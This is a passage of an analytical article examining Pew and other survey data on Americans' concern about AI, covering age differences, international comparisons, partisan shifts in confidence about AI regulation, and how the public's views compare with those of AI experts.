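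Concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12 points since 2023, almost cancelling out the 13-point rise among the young. A little of this fall comes from people ageing into the group. About a fifth of those now aged 50 to 64 were in the less worried 30–49 group in 2023, which might account for two of the 12 points. The rest seems to be people changing their minds, which Pew's reports don't explain. The latest drop, from 52% to 47%, is only just larger than the combined margin of error of 4.7 points.

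The eight-point gap between adults under 30 and those aged 50 to 64 is larger than its combined margin of error of 5.9 points, but the four-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is within its margin.

#### Which age group is the most pessimistic?

Which age group appears most concerned about AI depends on the survey question. The oldest adults have the highest figure in the table above, but they were the least likely to tell Gottfried and colleagues that AI would harm society.

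| Age | Society: negative | Society: positive | Society: not sure | Self: negative | Self: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 8% | 37% | 20% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 17% | 12% | 30% | 26% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 18% | 12% | 28% | 24% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 15% | 21% | 28% | 17% |

Much of the difference comes from the "not sure" option, which 21% of the oldest group chose. The concerned-or-excited question doesn't offer it, so an older person who feels vaguely uneasy has to choose concerned, excited or "equally both". Among people who didn't choose "not sure", 52% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 43% to 44% in each of the older groups. Views on speed differ little by age, with 61% to 65% of every group saying AI is advancing too quickly.

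Teenagers are more hopeful about AI than adults under 30. In the survey that McClain and colleagues published in February 2026, more 13- to 17-year-olds expected AI to do them good than harm over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30, 37% expect harm and 20% expect good. The teenagers came from a different panel, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is probably right.

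#### Why young adults might be worried

Jobs are the most obvious reason young adults are more worried about AI than people in their fifties. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The figure for all adults rose from 64% to 71%. But people aged 30 to 49 (74%) and 50 to 64 (72%) are about as likely to expect job losses, so this belief alone can't explain the difference in worry. Job losses may matter more to young adults because a 22-year-old will be working for all of those 20 years, while many 60-year-olds will have retired within five. Pew asked about jobs in the country as a whole, not about people's own jobs.

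Views about AI's effect on creativity and relationships differ more by age. In a June 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 61% of adults under 30 said AI will make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over. The figures for forming meaningful relationships were 58% and 40%. Young adults were also more likely to be highly concerned that people will become less able to do things on their own (57% vs. 46%). Older people chose "not sure" more often on creativity and relationships, which accounts for part of those two gaps.

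Some of young adults' concern may come from experience. A fifth of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, more than in any other age group. Yet 49% of under-30s told Kikuchi and colleagues that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said they do more to help. Under-30s were also divided on whether chatbots help their own creativity (25%) or hurt it (20%), whereas older groups were more clearly positive.

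Pew Research Center also found that 26% of young adults think it is extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI, compared with 56% of those 65 and over.

These findings don't prove what caused the rise in concern. Pew measured these opinions separately, and its reports don't examine whether the young people who expect job losses or weaker relationships are the same ones who became more concerned.

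A single survey also cannot separate the effects of generation from those of stage of life, and the 2026 figures fit both explanations equally well. Today's young adults may be worried because they grew up with social media, and if so they will stay wary of technology at 50. Or they may be worried because they are looking for their first jobs, and if so the worry should fade as they settle into careers.

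Young adults were the least worried group in 2021, so being young doesn't by itself make people worry about AI. Something changed over the next five years that affected them more than other age groups. The group's membership also changed, since roughly two-fifths of the people now aged 18 to 29 were under 18 in 2021 and too young to take part. To separate these explanations, Pew would need to follow people born in the same years as they get older, ideally by reporting how individual panelists' answers change.

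### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they were concerned or excited about AI. About half were mainly concerned in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited.

Pew widened the survey to 37 countries in 2026. Silver, Wike and colleagues (2026) report in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that the expectation of job losses is also especially widespread there. In the US, 71% expected job losses, the third-highest share, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*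 (2026). But national income can't fully explain concern, because in 2025 wealthy South Korea was the least worried country and much poorer Brazil was among the most worried.

Gallup also polled 37 countries, and Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found that optimism about AI outweighs concern across them, although people in Western countries express high levels of worry. Pew's results may be less optimistic partly because its question lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and in many countries more people choose that answer than either of the others.

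## Views on regulation, and how the figures are cited in debates on AI risk

In February 2026, 67% of Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. All of the increase was in the share with no confidence at all, which rose from 21% to 26%, while the share with "not too much" stayed at 41%. Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was as low as before, with 59% having little or none.

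Behind these figures, Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.)

| Little or no confidence in | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, all adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| The government, Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| The government, Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Companies, all adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |
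| Companies, Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies, Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

Pew's margin of error for each party was just over two points in 2026. If it was similar in 2024, even the smallest party change is about twice as large as chance would usually produce.

### Low confidence isn't the same as wanting rules

The 67% figure comes from a question about whether the government would regulate AI well, not whether it should, though people sometimes read it as support for regulation. Someone who wants strict rules but expects Congress to handle them badly would answer "none", and so would someone who wants the government to leave AI alone.

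Another question in the August 2024 survey comes much closer to measuring demand. McClain and colleagues asked whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. "Not far enough" won by 58% to 21%, with another 21% unsure. (The report's text says 16% of adults were unsure, but Pew's topline says 21%. The text seems to have swapped the public's figure with the experts'.)

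In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, but less likely to worry that it wouldn't go far enough (55% vs. 64%). This suggests that low confidence is not a good measure of wanting more rules.

Since 62% of adults lacked confidence and 58% feared too little regulation, at least 20% must have held both views. But everyone who feared too much regulation could also be among the 62%.

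Democrats' trust in the European Union also suggests that distrust of a government is different from distrust of regulation. The EU has a much broader AI law than the United States, and in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the US, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the US.

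The level of trust also depends heavily on the wording. In that March 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted the US "a lot" or "some" to regulate AI effectively. At almost the same time, an Ipsos poll found that only 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute, highlights the Ipsos figure as the lowest of any country surveyed. Pew polled a different set of countries, and Greece ranked below the US, with only 22% of Greeks trusting their country to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, 2025).

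The 2026 report doesn't repeat the question about whether regulation of AI will go too far or not far enough. Doubt about the government has grown since 2024, but Pew's results don't show whether demand for regulation has grown too.

### Why the parties may have swapped places

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. The obvious explanation for the party shift is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it.

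A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that having the other party in the White House adds *x* points to a group's lack of confidence, and that everything else that happened between the surveys added *t* points for everyone. Then Republicans' figure should change by *t* − *x* and Democrats' by *t* + *x*:

*t* − *x* = −9

*t* + *x* = 20

On these assumptions, a change of president moves each party by about 14.5 points (*x*), and lack of confidence also rose by about 5.5 points regardless of party (*t*).

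The timing fits, since Republicans were already the more trusting party by March 2025, two months after Trump took office, although Pew worded that question differently. Pew also found the pattern outside the US. In many of the 25 countries it polled that spring, trust in national AI regulation was related to party or to support for the governing coalition.

But the government's AI policy changed along with the president. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI risks in January 2025, and a Democrat who wanted stricter rules could have lost confidence because of that decision, no matter which president made it. Pew didn't ask people for their reasons, and two surveys can't separate the effect of a new president from the effect of his policies.

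The shift on companies is harder to explain by party loyalty, because elections don't change who runs companies. The same calculation gives *x* = 6.5 and almost no general change. Perhaps people associate the big AI companies with the administration, or perhaps Democrats worry more about companies when they expect nobody to supervise them.

54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, even though their own party held the White House.

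### Where the public and AI experts agree

McClain and colleagues also asked people who work on AI many of these questions. Their April 2025 report, which Gottfried co-wrote, compares the answers of 5,410 adults surveyed from 12 to 18 August 2024 with those of 1,013 AI experts surveyed from 14 August to 31 October. Pew interviewed 30 of the experts at length.

There is no list of American AI experts from which to draw a random sample, so McClain and colleagues made one from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024, including NeurIPS (a large machine-learning conference), trade shows, and meetings on ethics and government. They identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the US and emailed the 7,933 whose addresses they could find. The first invitations got so few replies that Pew paused until the autumn term and later began offering a $25 gift card. About 13% of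 those emailed took part.

Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the true make-up of the profession. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, Brian Kennedy, one of the report's authors, says the results represent only the experts who responded. Of these, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university, 40% were students, and only 21% worked for a private company. The "AI experts" were therefore mostly academics, many of them early in their careers, rather than staff of the companies building the most advanced models. Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for this group, but that doesn't cover the bigger risk that the 87% who didn't take part think differently.

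| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be negative | 35% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| More concerned that regulation won't go far enough | 58% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62% | 53% |
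| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

The gap in optimism between experts and the public is too wide for the make-up of the expert sample to explain. Male experts were much more likely than female experts to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% vs. 36%). If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still roughly three times the public's 17%.

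The agreement about companies is less secure. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of experts who worked for one. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the figure would be about 50%, so the experts' 55% is partly due to the large number of academics in Pew's sample.

The agreement on regulation is the most interesting result, because one might expect optimists to worry more about too much regulation. Since 56% of experts expected AI to be good for the country and 56% feared too little regulation, at least 12% held both views. One expert from a non-profit told Pew that too much regulation would leave the country behind, but that having no guardrails was "wild".

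### How others have used the figures

The best-known use of the expert survey is in Stanford HAI's AI Index, which reports that experts and the public "disagree on nearly everything" about where AI is heading, except that both expect it to harm elections and personal relationships. The index reports Pew's percentages and describes the experts accurately, but its conclusion is too sweeping, because about half of the public and 56% of the experts also expected AI to harm the news people get. The same chapter describes a strong consensus that AI threatens the jobs of cashiers, journalists and software engineers. The summary also leaves out the agreement on regulation, which isn't strictly about AI's future but matters more to a policymaker than most of the forecasts do.

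News coverage then simplified the finding further. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* repeats the "nearly everything" line, but Pew's comparison uses only one survey of experts, so it can't show that the gap is widening. A summary of a TechCrunch article on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, contrasts the 56% of experts who expect AI to benefit the country with the 10% of Americans who are more excited than concerned. Those figures come from different questions asked in different years. On the same question, the figures are 56% and 17%, so the mismatch adds seven points to the gap.

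The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which focuses heavily on risks from AI, used Pew's work more carefully. Its host Rob Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, about the public's distrust of both companies and government. Yam pointed out that experts share this distrust, and asked who was then supposed to govern AI. Pew's figures support this, since majorities distrust each institution, but they aren't necessarily the same people. In 2026, at least 26% of adults must have lacked confidence in both (67% + 59% − 100%). The true figure is probably much higher, but Pew hasn't published it.

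The Next Web (2026) linked the 67% in Gottfried's 2026 report to Washington's failure to produce a coherent framework for AI, which it said "appears to have registered with the public". That may explain some of the recent rise, but it can't explain most of the 67%, because 62% already lacked confidence in August 2024, under a different president. Republicans also became more confident during the period of supposed failure.

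Advocates also cite Pew. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), a report from the AI governance organisation Fathom, opens by citing Pew for the claim that Americans lag behind the rest of the world in optimism about AI, and uses this to argue that American governance of AI has reached a crucial point. The source is Pew's survey of 25 countries, not Gottfried's work. That survey supports the slightly weaker claim that Americans are among the most concerned of the publics polled.

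The AI Index's comparison and the 80,000 Hours interview draw on the report Gottfried co-wrote. Of these uses, only The Next Web's reading of the 67% figure draws on the report he led.

### What opinion figures can justify

People who want stronger rules can make a good case from these polls. In Pew's survey, 58% of Americans feared too little regulation and 21% feared too much, with majorities of both parties in the first group. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which polls all 50 states, also found that more people thought federal regulation wouldn't go far enough (41%) than thought it would go too far (27%). Stanford HAI reports that "not far enough" led in every state. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a more direct question, and majorities across party lines said the government has not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans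 are increasingly concerned about AI*.

Republicans and Democrats also share a general concern about AI, but concern within each party has been less steady than the national figure suggests. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Since 2023, that share had fallen nine points among Republicans and risen five among Democrats, so the national total barely changed. These shifts matter to any argument that relies on steady concern, because another change of government could alter the balance again.

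The opposing argument is that unease about AI isn't a position on policy, and it is strongest when someone infers views on regulation from general concern. In Pew's June 2025 survey, concern was only nine points higher among people 65 and over than among adults under 30. Views on regulation differed far more by age in the Civic Health and Institutions Project's results for the same year. People 65 and over chose "not far enough" over "too far" by 51% to 16%, while adults under 30 split almost evenly, 38% to 35%. Young people can worry about both AI and the government's response to it.

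The project's 41% is also 17 points below Pew's 58%, and about a third of the project's respondents weren't sure. The surveys are fairly reliable on which way opinion leans but not on how many people hold each view, so it would be a mistake to quote either figure as "the share of Americans who want AI regulated."

Answers also change when a question includes a trade-off. When Ipsos and Google asked Americans to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting industries through regulation, 53% chose the advances and 44% chose protection. Google has an interest in the subject, and the question is poor evidence against safety rules because protecting industries is quite different from preventing accidents or misuse. But the result does show that a majority worried about lax regulation won't necessarily support every proposed rule.

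Pollsters can ask about particular rules. In the 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. Unlike the 58%, that figure can support a disclosure law, though Ipsos didn't mention any cost. In its questions on regulation, Pew doesn't name any law, distinguish a licence for training powerful models from a label on AI-generated images, or ask how AI ranks against prices or health care as a priority for Congress.

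The figures are weakest on catastrophic risk. Pew came closest to the subject when it asked how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years, and 35% of the public said extremely or very likely. Pew didn't define major harm, so someone thinking of mass unemployment, a wave of fraud or human extinction could give the same answer. Roughly one in ten adults gave loss of control as their main reason for seeing high risks, which is closer to catastrophic risk, though some of them meant weak regulation.

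Even with a better question, what people want would still be different from what they predict. If most Americans want stricter rules, a democratic government has a reason to consider them, even if experts think the fears are overblown. But major harm is no more likely because 35% expect it. Nor do the 46% of experts who call it unlikely settle the question, especially since they answered in 2024 and most of the experts Pew emailed never replied.
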